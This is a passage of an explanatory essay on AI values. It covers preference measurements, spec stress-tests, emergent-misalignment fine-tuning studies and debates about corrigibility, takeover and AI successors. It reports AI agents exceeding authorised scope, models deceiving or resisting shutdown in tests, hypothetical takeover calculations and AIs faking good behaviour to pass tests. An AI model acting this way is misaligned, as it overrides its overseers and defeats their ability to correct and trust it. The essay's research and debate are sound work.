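| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 3.7 |

Comparing the largest of five values with the smallest exaggerates the typical change. Between any two settings, the median exchange rate shifted by a factor of about 1.5. Some of the most extreme results, with factors of 20 or more, may also come from dividing by a utility close to zero. But the monetary equivalent of saving a life still nearly doubled between settings for the median outcome, and human life was among the least stable of the six categories studied.

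When the task was a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when the task was a video script, and for none in the other settings. Testing only the school essay could therefore lead to an alarming report that the model cares more about its own values than about human lives, while testing only the news article could lead to a reassuring one.

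Rephrasing the question had less effect than changing the task. In a companion experiment, models ranked countries on traits such as having "better vibes" or a more interesting culture. For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the task made a statistically significant difference in 37 per cent of tests, paraphrasing in 10 per cent, and adjusting the randomness of its output in 5 per cent.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both the most capable model and the most sensitive to the task. That makes it hard to assume that more capable models will settle into one fixed set of values, as the trend in *Utility Engineering* might suggest. But a model's answers can change without its values changing, just as a ghostwriter might choose one example for a teenager's school essay and another for a Reddit post without changing her opinions. Trhlik and colleagues say their experiment can't separate a change in a model's preferences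 from a change in its prediction of what the user expects.

### Where laboratories' models differ

Researchers look for disagreements between AI models by asking hard questions, because easy ones tend not to reveal them. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) started with model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how their models should behave. Their principles can conflict, such as respecting a user's wishes and protecting her from harm. The study generated more than 300,000 scenarios that forced a choice between values and tested twelve leading models on them.

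Models from different families had systematically different priorities, even though their developers train them for similar purposes. Scenarios on which the models disagreed strongly had 5 to 13 times as many violations of the specification. The specification often seems to have been at fault, because its principles contradicted each other or were too vague to settle the case. When the specification doesn't settle a case, each model apparently follows tendencies that its developer may never have chosen.

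This is compatible with the high correlations in *Utility Engineering*, because the two studies used different kinds of questions. *Utility Engineering* included outcomes as different as kayaks and asteroids, on which most agents agree, while the other study used questions chosen to be dilemmas. Together the results roughly match Alexander's description of human moral systems, which agree over a range of cases and diverge beyond it. A powerful AI that was reshaping the world would face far more dilemmas, so the disagreements may be more informative than the average similarity.

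Models can sound much alike when they write freely. Trhlik and colleagues had nine models write 2,500 texts each on 100 topics and scored them for emotions and personality traits. The models' rankings changed with the kind of text, but the differences were tiny, with a median of 0.3 percentage points. This is weak evidence of shared values, though, because two people can share a pleasant tone and disagree about euthanasia.

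Values also differ between releases of a model. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) gave clinical decisions to practising physicians and to twelve models, each from a different company, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The physicians could not see the scenarios' value labels or other people's answers. The study concludes that a model's profile of values is specific to one version, so a hospital that checked one version would need to check again after an update.

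### Models beside human surveys

*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) compares models with people directly, by giving both the same questionnaire on Schwartz's ten values. The leading models form a tight cluster that lies mostly outside the human range. Most of them are closest to the same human "archetype", an idealised profile that itself lies outside the normal range for real people. On the study's measure of distance, proprietary models average 87 per cent above the human baseline and open models 43 per cent.

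Values far from the average person's aren't necessarily bad. Someone who always rated kindness highest and power lowest would be an outlier too, and might be a good neighbour. The study says the models meet the human range at its "most prescribed edge", which suggests that they answer as people are supposed to. If so, they have learned the ideals we profess better than our actual mixture of motives. This could make them kinder than we are, or they could be missing things we value but seldom boast about, such as idleness, rivalry and being left alone.

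Models seem to have the opposite problem when they portray other people. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) compared models' answers for different countries with survey results on six dimensions of culture. The models' answers for all countries clustered near the middle of almost every dimension, while the survey results were much further apart. An AI that relied on such answers to decide what Pakistanis or Swedes want would treat them as more alike than they are.

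These comparisons assume that a model has a stable set of answers to compare. Khan and colleagues tested that assumption and two others that survey studies often make: that a model that agrees with a culture on a few issues will agree with it on others, and that a prompt can reliably make a model answer from a particular culture's point of view. They found serious problems with this kind of evaluation, including that many results depend on how the test is designed. People's answers also change with a questionnaire's wording, but we can compare their answers with how they live. If a man says he values his family above everything, his friends can also consider whether he has phoned his mother in the past year.

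### From answers to actions

Nearly all the evidence so far is about stated preferences. Mazeika and colleagues tried to go further by asking open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. The second critic objected that this still tests what a model says it would do. Mazeika replied that, for a language model, saying something is effectively doing it. That is a reasonable point about a chatbot that gives advice, because giving advice is what it does, but it is less convincing for an agent that can send emails, spend money and run code.

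Tests that use simulated tasks come closer to measuring how models act. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) scores the values that models show while working as agents in simulated environments, using several established lists of human values. It also changes the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work. On one list of moral concerns, GPT-5.4 scored 7.8 for purity in one harness and 4.5 in another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranged from 3.5 to 6.1, and Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, from 3.5 to 7.0. In the simplest harness, the three models differed by only 1.6 points, so the software around a model affected this score more than the choice of model did.

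Other scores were steadier, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6's for loyalty, which stayed between 7.8 and 8.1. Kimi K2.5 scored 8.2 for care in three harnesses, well above the other two models, but only 5.1 in a fourth. If a company tests a model in one harness and sells it in another, the model may therefore behave rather differently for customers than it did in testing.

Choices in simulated tasks also depend on what an agent expects to happen. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) separates the utility of an outcome from the value of an action, $Q_\theta(s,a)$, which is the utility that an agent with preferences $\theta$ can expect if it takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and then plays as well as possible. Agents with the same preferences can act differently if they plan differently or have different views of their partners.

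Suppose an agent has 10 coins and can either keep them or hand them all to a partner. If it hands them over, they triple to 30, and the partner then either returns 15 or keeps everything. An agent that cares only about its own coins should hand them over if it thinks the chance $p$ of a return is above two thirds, since $15p$ is then more than 10. An agent that cares equally about both players' coins should always hand them over, because the players' total rises from 10 to 30. If a model hands over its coins, we can't tell whether it is generous or just expects the partner to return some. If it keeps them, it may be selfish, or it may be bad at working out what happens next. A single game can't separate these possibilities, but researchers can do so by varying the odds and the partner across several games.

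How a model acts when the consequences are real is the hardest thing to study, because nobody should put a model in charge of a hospital just to see which patients it would save. A simulation is a good substitute only if the model would act the same way with real patients, and a capable model may be able to tell that the patients are simulated.

In 2026, AI agents on several occasions acted outside the scope their developers had authorised. These incidents show that an agent can overstep its limits even if its model does well on a questionnaire, but they are much weaker evidence of what the agent valued. It might have misunderstood the limits, or cared about them less than about finishing its task, like the Go-playing AI that robs a bank to win. It might also have wanted something unrelated to the task. Investigators could learn more by giving the same agent a different task under the same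 limits. If it stopped overstepping them once doing so no longer helped with the task, that would suggest overzealous work rather than a separate ambition, although an agent clever enough to hide a separate ambition might stop too.

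## Will AI systems trained on human data keep human-like values as they grow more capable?

Today's chatbots learned most of what they know from human writing, and they mostly talk as though they had ordinary human values. If that lasts, the AI systems that come to determine much of what happens in the world may have roughly the same values as us. But a system can learn what people value without adopting those values, and good behaviour in a chatbot is limited evidence of how a system that could take control would behave.

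### Knowing and caring

When language models began to give sensible answers to moral questions, people on AI forums asked whether this had disproved value fragility, since a model trained on millions of opinions about what makes life good is very unlikely to miss something like our dislike of boredom. Others replied that they had always expected a superintelligent AI to understand human values but worried that it wouldn't care about them, just as a con man understands trust very well and uses what he knows to take people's money.

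One optimist answered that developers could have a language model rate possible futures as a thoughtful person would, then build an AI that aims for the highly rated ones. The language model wouldn't need to care about anything, because its ratings would be the goal. But a powerful planner might find a future that the language model had mistakenly rated far too highly, which is another case of extremal Goodhart. The proposal therefore depends on whether the ratings become reliable faster than planners become good at finding errors in them. The ratings might be good enough for AIs of moderate ability, which don't search as hard.

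### Many motives for the same behaviour

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that developers can't count on AI systems having the motives they want. *IABIED Book Review* quotes the book's thesis that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, everyone on Earth will die.

Training adjusts the numbers inside a network until its behaviour scores well, and many different motives can produce the same behaviour. Suppose an assistant always admits its mistakes during training. It might care about the truth, like approval, have learned that graders reward admitting mistakes, or have a mixture of impulses that we have no words for. Its developers would see the same behaviour in each case. The motives would lead to different behaviour only in new conditions, such as when the assistant could hide a mistake from every grader.

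In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith sets out the rest of the argument. An AI trained this way ends up with a tangle of strange drives, and the world it would like best is worthless to people. If it is superintelligent, it can take over and create that world.

*Value is Fragile* describes an AI that has every human value except one. Yudkowsky now thinks current technology is too crude for such a near miss. In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, he says an AI might get parts of human values roughly right in training, but what it wanted most outside training would be very different from what its developers had hoped. A page on the book's website, *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, adds that engineers who could give a superintelligence every good value except a love of novelty could almost surely also stop it from acting before they had finished.

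Another page there, *If AIs are trained on human data*, accepts that human data makes an AI likelier to care about human concepts, but denies that this helps much. It offers the comparison of monkeys at typewriters, which are far more likely to produce the first act of *Hamlet*, with the typing errors corrected, than the complete works of Shakespeare, but still have no real chance of doing so. The comparison assumes that training picks motives almost at random. Critics of the book reply that networks tend to learn the simpler patterns among those that fit their training. A model that already has a concept of honesty may learn "be honest" more easily than a complicated rule that gives the same answers. If so, training is more likely to produce human-like motives than the comparison suggests. But "say what graders like" is also quite simple, and nobody has shown that the simplest motive for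 a network to learn is always the one we would choose.

### Evolution as a precedent

The book's main example of training gone wrong is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors with a taste for sweet food and sex, because in their world both led to more descendants. We still have those tastes, but sucralose and contraception let us satisfy them without the calories or the children. As the economist Robin Hanson paraphrases the lesson in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, knowing how evolution or training shaped a mind tells you little about what it will want in other conditions. AI Frontiers' summary of the book presents the analogy as a warning to anyone who thinks that if we keep selecting friendly AIs, we will end up with friendly AIs.

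*The Evolution Argument Sucks* objects that evolution has no goals, so humans can't have betrayed them. The argument can easily be restated to avoid this objection, because it only needs a difference between what selection favoured and what people came to want. The essay's more serious objection is that we can now watch how trained AIs behave in unfamiliar situations, and even poor evidence of that kind is better than an analogy with evolution. In *The Standard Analogy*, a comic dialogue about the same dispute, a character looks forward to hearing empirical evidence about AI and is annoyed to get the story of human evolution again.

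Training also involves people who know what they want. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy* compares training to breeding animals. Someone who wants gentle dogs can test each litter with unfamiliar people and in unfamiliar places, and breed only from the puppies that stay gentle. Natural selection never tested our ancestors in this way. Carlsmith notes that a few tests would have shown quite clearly that they didn't value reproduction for its own sake, and they weren't hiding it. However, an AI that understood its situation might hide its motives, and people would find it hard to test an AI that was cleverer than they were.

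Carlsmith also points out that natural selection couldn't have made our ancestors want to maximise their genetic fitness, because nobody had that concept until recently. But an AI learns what "honest" and "helpful" mean from human text before its developers start rewarding honesty and helpfulness, so those concepts could become its motives.

The analogy also suggests that an AI's conditions could change very suddenly, as ours did when culture and technology took off. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* traces our sudden change to a limit peculiar to evolution. For most of our history, nearly everything a person learned was lost when they died. Progress became much faster once people could pass on much of what they knew. AI training doesn't start with that limit, so removing it can't cause a similar leap, though AI could still improve very quickly for other reasons. Given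 these objections, evolution proves that selection can produce minds with aims other than those selected for, but it is a poor guide to how often careful training will do so.

### Shared concepts and negotiated values

Some researchers expect AIs to share many of our concepts even without copying them from us. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, developed by the AI researcher John Wentworth, the structure of the world makes certain concepts useful to almost any mind that has to predict it. The concept "tree", for example, summarises a lot of information about a great many cells, so anything that needed to predict a forest would probably end up with a similar concept. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, that neural networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they become more capable, even if some learn from pictures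 and others from text. They compared which items different networks treated as similar and found that more capable networks agreed more, though the agreement was far from complete.

Researchers who look inside today's networks often find patterns that correspond to human concepts. Carlsmith takes this as some evidence of similarity but warns of serious selection effects, presumably because people notice the patterns they can recognise. Image classifiers identify most photographs correctly, but they can misidentify specially altered pictures that wouldn't fool a person, so they must process images somewhat differently from us.

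An AI could share all our concepts without sharing our goals. Carlsmith observes that a paperclip maximiser could have the same concept of a paperclip as humans do, though no human has had its goal. But he thinks that having human concepts early in training makes an AI more likely to build its motives from them. Those motives could still be bad, since human writing also describes greed and revenge.

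Shard theory gives a more hopeful account of how motives develop. Its supporters think a mind has many partial values, or shards, each of which grew because it was useful in certain situations during training. A child might have separate shards for sharing with her friends, obeying her mother and winning at games. When a mind meets a situation that none of its values can handle, it looks for a new value that is compatible with the old ones. Suppose a woman who believes in being kind and not stealing has to choose between charities. Utilitarianism would help her choose, but it would also require her to do things she thinks are wrong, so she adopts a limited version that doesn't override her existing morals. Shard theorists think much of moral philosophy consists of this process, and that many kinds of learning system would do something similar.

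In *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, the shard theorist Quintin Pope thinks AIs could form values through a process like the one that forms human values. He thinks human data should make this easier because it contains many more examples of people with several goals than of people with only one.

On this view, an AI's values can overlap partly with ours, and a partial overlap is worth something. One critic replied that values have a great many dimensions, so small differences add up. We can see the effect with the overlapping bell curves from the surveys of human values. If two groups differ by $d$ standard deviations on each of $n$ independent dimensions, their overlap is

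$$2\,\Phi\left(-\frac{d\sqrt{n}}{2}\right).$$

A difference of 0.5 leaves an overlap of 80 per cent on one dimension, 43 per cent on 10 dimensions and about 1 per cent on 100.

A shard theorist might not mind this much. If the AI divides its resources among its values roughly in proportion to their strength, a weak concern for people could be enough, because the universe is large and keeping some humans alive and comfortable would take only a small share of its resources. But the division might not be so proportional, particularly if no amount of resources would fully satisfy one of the values. Negotiation also can't protect a value the AI never had, so it wouldn't help with Häggström's paperclip maximiser. Some critics doubt that AIs would do this kind of philosophy unless developers designed them to. Human moral reasoning draws on instincts for following norms and for challenging them,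 and an AI may have neither.

### What a little bad training does

Experiments on emergent misalignment give more direct evidence of how an AI's character generalises. Researchers train a model to do one narrow harmful thing and find that it starts behaving badly in general. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) recounts how they fine-tuned a language model, or trained it further, on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code. The model began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. It gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on eight questions that the researchers had selected, and 6 per cent of the time on 48 questions that they had fixed in advance.

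Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on the same sort of code presented as material for a security course, and most of the effect disappeared. It seems likely that the original model had learned something about the kind of person who would secretly give people insecure code.

Fine-tuning on bad advice has the same effect. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models, each fine-tuned on bad advice about medicine, finance or sport, on 168 prompts outside those subjects, with eight answers to each prompt. The medical and sports models each gave misaligned answers 27 per cent of the time, and the financial model did so 35 per cent of the time.

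These rates are hard to compare across studies, because they depend on the questions and on how researchers judge the answers. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, therefore used one procedure to test eight open models, each fine-tuned separately on 13 sets of data. They looked for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and hostility to humans, and left out any question on the subject of the fine-tuning. If a model behaved badly at a rate $r$ before fine-tuning and $r'$ afterwards, its score was

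$$\Delta = \frac{r'-r}{1-r},$$

the share of the possible deterioration that actually happened. A model that went from 20 per cent to 60 per cent would score 0.5.

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 |

The number before the "B" in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters, which has no clear relationship with the score. The two newest models did best, but the score at the bottom may be misleading because the fine-tuning method left much of that model's unusual architecture untouched. Ministral's score, at the top, may be too high because the model also became less capable, and less capable models make more mistakes that look like bad behaviour. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned each model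 only once on each dataset, so another run might give a somewhat different order.

They also found that the usual eight questions can miss a lot. In 68 per cent of cases where two fine-tuned models had identical rates on those questions, the models differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of the eight kinds of behaviour. Fine-tuning on insecure code produced an average rate of zero on the usual questions but a score of 0.18 for discrimination.

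### Why does the bad behaviour spread?

Many researchers think that a language model already contains something like a set of characters, or personas, and that harmful training strengthens a bad one. To test this, Nadaf gave a 14-billion-parameter model the same text twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once with one describing the speaker as cautious, and compared the model's internal activity. The differences were similar across four unrelated topics, so the model seemed to have a general pattern for recklessness before anyone had trained it to misbehave.

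Nadaf then removed this pattern from the model's activity throughout harmful fine-tuning, and the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero. Removing a random pattern of the same size made no difference. Adding the recklessness pattern to a model with no harmful training produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that the pattern contributes to misaligned answers in that model, although removing it also stopped the model from learning the narrow harmful behaviour.

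Nadaf's results fit the security-course story less well. The versions trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time, while those trained on the educational version did so 4.5 to 8.0 per cent of the time. The first step of training pushed the model further towards misaligned answers with the insecure code than with the educational version, but this difference didn't show up in its later behaviour.

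Becoming bad in general may be the easiest way for a model to learn to do one bad thing. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) describes earlier work that found broad misalignment easier to induce than narrow misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule while fine-tuning a model on risky financial advice, but didn't find a version that learned the advice equally well and behaved much better elsewhere.

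Almost any further training may weaken a model's earlier safety training, which could explain some of the effect without villains. Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on people's online answers to chemistry questions. Even the most popular answers caused some misalignment, though the most unpopular caused more. Weakened safety training can't be the whole explanation, because Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned models on harmless answers to the same prompts, and those models hardly changed.

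The change may also be less permanent than it looks. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that when a few good examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost at once, the effect depended largely on a difference in the length of the answers. After making the lengths similar, the researchers could push the models back and forth between good and bad behaviour.

Both sides of the debate about AI values cite these experiments. Optimists point out that the models turn bad in recognisably human ways. A model that learns to give dangerous medical advice and then praises dictators apparently has a general idea of badness, which it must have got from people. If the effects of bad training spread this way, the effects of good training may too, and developers wouldn't need to cover every situation.

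Pessimists point out that the researchers did not train the model to praise dictators, and Yudkowsky and Soares would predict such unintended results. A few thousand examples were enough to change how a carefully trained assistant behaved. The experiments seem to support the optimists' view of the concepts models learn and the pessimists' view of how firmly models hold good values. They are weaker evidence about drives that would emerge only in a much more powerful AI, because the researchers supplied the bad examples and the misbehaviour appeared straight away.

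### An AI that just says no

Carlsmith, who was about to join the AI company Anthropic when he wrote his essay, isn't sure that today's AIs are very alien. When they have deceived people or resisted shutdown in tests, it was mostly for reasons we can understand, such as finishing a task or avoiding harm. He hadn't yet seen a worrying case of an AI going rogue to pursue a really strange goal. He also complains that people treat bad behaviour as evidence that alignment is hard without treating good behaviour in new situations as evidence that it is easy.

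One reader replied that good behaviour should hardly change a pessimist's mind, because an AI that cared only about reward would also behave well for as long as people could control it. That is a fair point about such an AI, but pessimists should still worry a little less each time an AI has a chance to misbehave and doesn't, unless they were already certain it would behave well.

Carlsmith's main argument works even if AIs do have strange drives. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that an AI free to optimise the whole future would need almost exactly the right values. Yudkowsky calls an AI we could trust to do this a "sovereign". Carlsmith doesn't think we should try to build one, and points out that even a sovereign with perfect values would probably take over, because it could do more good that way. He would prefer AIs that follow instructions and refuse to resist shutdown, seize power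 or otherwise go rogue. Researchers often call such AIs "corrigible".

An AI's refusal to take over can be effective without being precise. The AI described earlier scored a successful takeover 1 and a future under human control only 0.01, so even a 2 per cent chance of success was worth taking. If it also dislikes the act of taking over, by an amount $c$ on the same scale, it tries only when its chance of success is above $0.01+c$. If $c$ is 0.5, it needs a chance of more than 51 per cent. If $c$ is 1.2 or 1.5, it never tries, and the difference doesn't matter. This holds even though its favourite future may be as worthless to us as before.

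The refusal has to apply to the AI's own actions as it chooses them. A person with a strict rule against lying won't lie today even to avoid telling five lies next week. Similarly, Carlsmith's ideal AI asks whether an action follows its instructions, and doesn't try to maximise instruction-following in the world. An AI that did try to maximise it might resist shutdown so that it could follow more instructions later.

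Carlsmith thinks an AI could have slightly strange concepts and still be safe. He imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", which matched honesty throughout training but differs from it in some odd cases. This AI is dangerous only if the two concepts differ in a case where dishonesty would be catastrophic. People's ideas of honesty differ too, and we still manage to trust one another. He compares this to recognising cats, which takes a less exact idea of a cat than making the most catlike picture possible. Similarly, an AI deciding whether to refuse only has to sort actions into acceptable and unacceptable, while a sovereign AI would be trying to make the world fit its concepts as closely as possible.

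Carlsmith accepts that people will want some AIs to pursue goals over years, such as making money for a company. These AIs would have some reason to seek power, so they would need to firmly refuse to do so. But few customers will ask an AI to optimise every galaxy for the rest of time. He also says he hasn't seen an argument that restraint is as fragile as value is supposed to be. Such an argument would have to show that a slightly wrong rule for rejecting actions probably leads to a catastrophic grab for power.

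### Would the restraint last?

An AI that has a strong goal will look for ways round any of its own rules that block it. If it won't lie, it may look for a plan that misleads people without making a false statement. Suppose it rejects 99 in every 100 rogue plans it considers, and its mistakes are independent. The chance that it accepts at least one rogue plan is about 5 per cent if it considers five, and over 99 per cent if it considers 500. A more capable AI can think of more plans, so a rule that was good enough for one model might not be for its successor.

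Making the rule stronger helps only up to a point. An AI with an absolute ban on lying might focus so much on making sure nothing it said could possibly count as a lie that it would be useless for anything else. Carlsmith therefore expects that such rules will need a limited weight, so a big enough gain could outweigh them.

Human motives might not be reliable in a superintelligence either. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Steven Byrnes (2026) considers a future AI that learns much like a brain and has versions of our social instincts. He worries that people are honest and helpful partly because they might get caught if they weren't. When he feels tempted to lie, he pictures somebody finding out and feels ashamed. A superintelligence could be practically certain that nobody would find out.

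Byrnes also gives reasons for optimism. People sometimes try to live up to the standards of Jesus, or even of a cartoon character, though neither will expose them if they fall short. Lee Kuan Yew had great power in Singapore for 30 years and, in Byrnes's view, stayed fairly sane and humble. But plenty of people with unchecked power have become much worse, and Byrnes went back and forth on this for a long time. He also worries that an AI's desires for particular outcomes would gradually squash its desire to be a certain kind of person.

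Yudkowsky and Soares expect restraint to fail because a superintelligence would constantly face situations unlike anything in its training. Carlsmith replies that this depends on how developers introduce new abilities. They could make an AI more capable while it had no real opportunity to go rogue, test it thoroughly at that level, and only then give it more freedom. The AI would still face new opportunities, but it would be the same AI they had tested. This approach would take patience, and it assumes that the AI doesn't fake good behaviour to pass the tests.

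Carlsmith finds the prospect of relying on superintelligent AIs with strange drives extremely frightening. He hopes we can get through the next stage with AIs of intermediate ability, which have fewer ways to take over and only need to follow instructions about as reliably as today's models do. Their most important job would be to help us find a way to build superintelligence that doesn't depend on strange minds continuing to refuse chances to take over.

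## Would AI successors be more foreign to us than our own descendants?

Preventing AIs with strange drives from controlling the future makes sense only if whoever controlled it instead would be better. If AIs never take over, our descendants will control the future, and their values may also end up far from ours. The economist Robin Hanson thinks people overestimate how much AIs will differ from us and underestimate how much our descendants will.

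### AIs as descendants

Hanson defends the claim about AIs in Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*. He uses "genes" to mean whatever in you codes for how you and your descendants behave. These were mostly in DNA for billions of years, but he thinks most human genes in this sense have been in culture for at least the last ten thousand years. A girl who learns to read, haggle and tell jokes from her adoptive parents has inherited a lot of their genes by this definition. An AI could inherit ours in the same way. Developers want AIs to fit into human society, so they are giving them tendencies to value things like laughter, love, friendship, art, law and liberty. Hanson expects AIs to pass these tendencies on when they help to build better AIs.

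He concludes that people who fear AI are misapplying an instinct. We evolved to fear strange and powerful rivals who live alongside us, but evolution generally favours those who favour their own descendants, however odd the descendants are. He compares the fear of AI to a proposal to ban anyone from leaving Earth, on the grounds that space is so big that its inhabitants would eventually dominate and might kill everyone back home. No rivals live in space yet, and the people who would one day live there would be our descendants too.

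The appeal to evolution is weak. People who use contraception aren't trying to spread their genes as widely as possible, so a mistake by evolution's standard needn't be a mistake by theirs. Hanson's definition also includes successors that nearly everyone would hate. An AI that had learned engineering, accounting and contract law from us would carry many of our "genes", and could use them all to make paperclips. The comparison with space settlement assumes the point in dispute, because the first settlers would be people, who would take human values with them.

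### Is the fear of AI a prejudice?

Hanson has accused people who worry about AI of "othering" the AIs, and says that "hate" and "intolerance" aren't overly strong words for their attitude. As Carlsmith reconstructs the accusation, these people fear future AIs more than future humans because they expect AIs to be more likely to kill people and seize their property, and to have values that would make the future nearly worthless. On this argument, neither expectation is true, so the extra fear must be arbitrary partiality towards their own group.

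Carlsmith points out that Yudkowsky and others who share his fears don't mind that AIs run on silicon, and would generally care about an AI that could be happy. Fear of people who are different is also sometimes reasonable. If Bob likes murdering people, it isn't bigotry to want to keep him away from power. So the accusation of bigotry depends on whether the expectations about AIs are false, and Carlsmith finds Hanson's case for this weak. He thinks Hanson moves too quickly from the claim that developers will train AIs to fit into the human economy to the conclusion that AIs will have similar values. Hanson also assumes that laws and social pressure would still protect people if AIs had most of the hard power.

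One reader thought Carlsmith had missed one of Hanson's arguments, that AIs won't form a single side. Smart people could in principle gang up on everyone else and win, but they don't, because they have different interests and don't think of themselves as a team. This is a good objection to stories in which all AIs act together. It is less reassuring if none of the AI factions cares about people, since we could lose out whichever won.

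### If human values would drift anyway

Human values have changed dramatically over the centuries. Hanson thinks the main causes were competition, chance, and economic and technological change, and that careful reasoning played little part. He expects our descendants' values to keep changing, and faster, with or without AI. In *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, Hanania describes the artificial rulers Hanson predicts as "our deformed and misshapen descendants" rather than a completely alien force.

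Carlsmith suspects that Hanson exaggerates how horrified the ancient Greeks would be by our values if they had time to think about them. But even if Hanson is right, and our descendants' values would drift until their world was as worthless to us as one full of paperclips, we would have a reason to worry about human drift too, and no reason to stop worrying about AI.

Robin Hanson argues that preventing AI successors from having foreign values may be worse than the foreign values themselves. He has described demanding fully aligned AIs as demanding that they be "totally eternally enslaved or mind-controlled". In *2012 Robin Hanson comment on "Intelligence Explosion"* he compares setting our successors' values to extreme brainwashing of children, and warns that stopping every team from building AIs with unapproved values would take global control. He calls this "value totalitarianism", but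 admits that it is an option worth considering.

Carlsmith shares some of this discomfort but thinks the comparison with brainwashing is confused. Suppose a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Sally, a paperclip maximiser, and you divert it towards a button that will create Bill, who lives by strict moral rules. You haven't tampered with Sally's mind, because Sally never existed. Steering the future away from paperclips also doesn't require anyone to stop today's opinions from changing.

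Hanson also asks whether we aren't glad that the Greeks didn't make us more like them. We are, but nearly everyone is glad of whatever process gave them their values. If we created beings who wanted as much suffering as possible, they too would be glad that we hadn't interfered. Carlsmith thinks we should ask instead whether the Greeks would be glad on reflection. Aristotle, for example, thought that some people were slaves by nature. If hearing the arguments against slavery would have changed his mind, then preventing abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards. It is easy to accept changes in values that earlier people would endorse on reflection, but Hanson can't rely on this, since he denies that reasoning had much to do with the change. He seems to think that the Greeks would be horrified by us even on reflection, and that we should still follow their example by not making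 our successors more like us. Carlsmith can't see why that would be good.

Some drift is harmless even if no argument caused it. Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars* recounts a conversation between Robin and Katja, apparently Robin Hanson and Katja Grace. Katja enjoys broccoli and wouldn't mind coming to prefer another food, as long as she still ate food she liked. But she would mind if AIs only wanted profit. Robin replies that people already want profit, but Katja thinks they mostly want it as a means to other things, such as being liked. On her view, tastes can change a great deal while the underlying values survive.

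Gradual change also gives people a chance to notice what they are losing and object. Suppose each generation keeps 95 per cent of its resemblance to the one before, and nobody tries to correct the drift. After $n$ generations, the remaining resemblance is $0.95^n$, or 60 per cent after 10 generations and 8 per cent after 50. Fifty human generations take more than a thousand years. AI companies release new models several times a year, so if each model learned its values from the last, fifty generations could pass in under twenty years. Even if AIs drifted no further per generation than people do, people alive today would have to live with the result and have much less time to correct it.

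Too much control could also prevent good things from happening. Conitzer, a computer scientist, imagines that ants had aligned humans with their own wishes. In one version, the humans never develop science and presumably miss many other things we value. The ants wouldn't see this as a loss, but people in their position might, because many hope the future will contain good things that nobody has thought of yet. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, add that it is far from obvious that we should align AIs with human preferences at all, since some humans are sadists.

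### What would a good successor be like?

Google's co-founder Larry Page and Elon Musk fell out over this question in 2015. According to a *Business Insider* story quoted by Scott Alexander in *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), Page called Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life, and Musk replied that he was pro-human. Alexander could side with either man, depending on what the AIs are like.

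In his optimistic story, AIs and cyborgs settle the galaxy and remember us fondly. We wouldn't understand their art, any more than a caveman would understand *Ulysses*, but it would still be art. They would have politics, philosophy and monuments to the great robots of the past. In his pessimistic story, an unconscious paperclip maximiser kills everyone and expands as a cloud of tiny robots. It studies physics only when this helps it make paperclips, and it destroys the records of human history to use their atoms.

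Alexander thinks the real outcome would probably fall between these stories, so he asks which features make the difference. He puts consciousness first, because losing it might mean losing everything. He would also be happier with successors who were clearly separate individuals. Some chatbots already run as millions of copies, but a large group of copies working together might be more like a hive mind than a nation. Almost any capable AI would keep some curiosity, but art and music are less likely to survive. If people make art largely to show off to one another, AIs with a different sense of individuality might never make any, and music may be an accidental by-product of how human brains work.

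Some people hope to avoid the choice by merging with AI. Alexander doubts this will happen by default. He compares it to implanting swords in people's arms, which surgeons could do but nobody wants. A calculator in your head wouldn't be much better than one in your hand, and a real merger would require rewiring so much of the brain that it might no longer be yours. He thinks such mergers would also come too late to keep people competitive. For about ten years after a computer beat the world chess champion, a grandmaster working with a chess program could beat the program alone, but now the grandmaster adds nothing.

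### Does it matter whether they are conscious?

If an unconscious future would be worthless, a future without humans might have value only if our AI successors are conscious. Matthew Barnett argues in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* that they probably would be. Consciousness has probably evolved more than once, since octopuses and humans both seem to be conscious and their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. Most theories of consciousness also explain it by how a mind processes information, and AIs could process information in the relevant ways.

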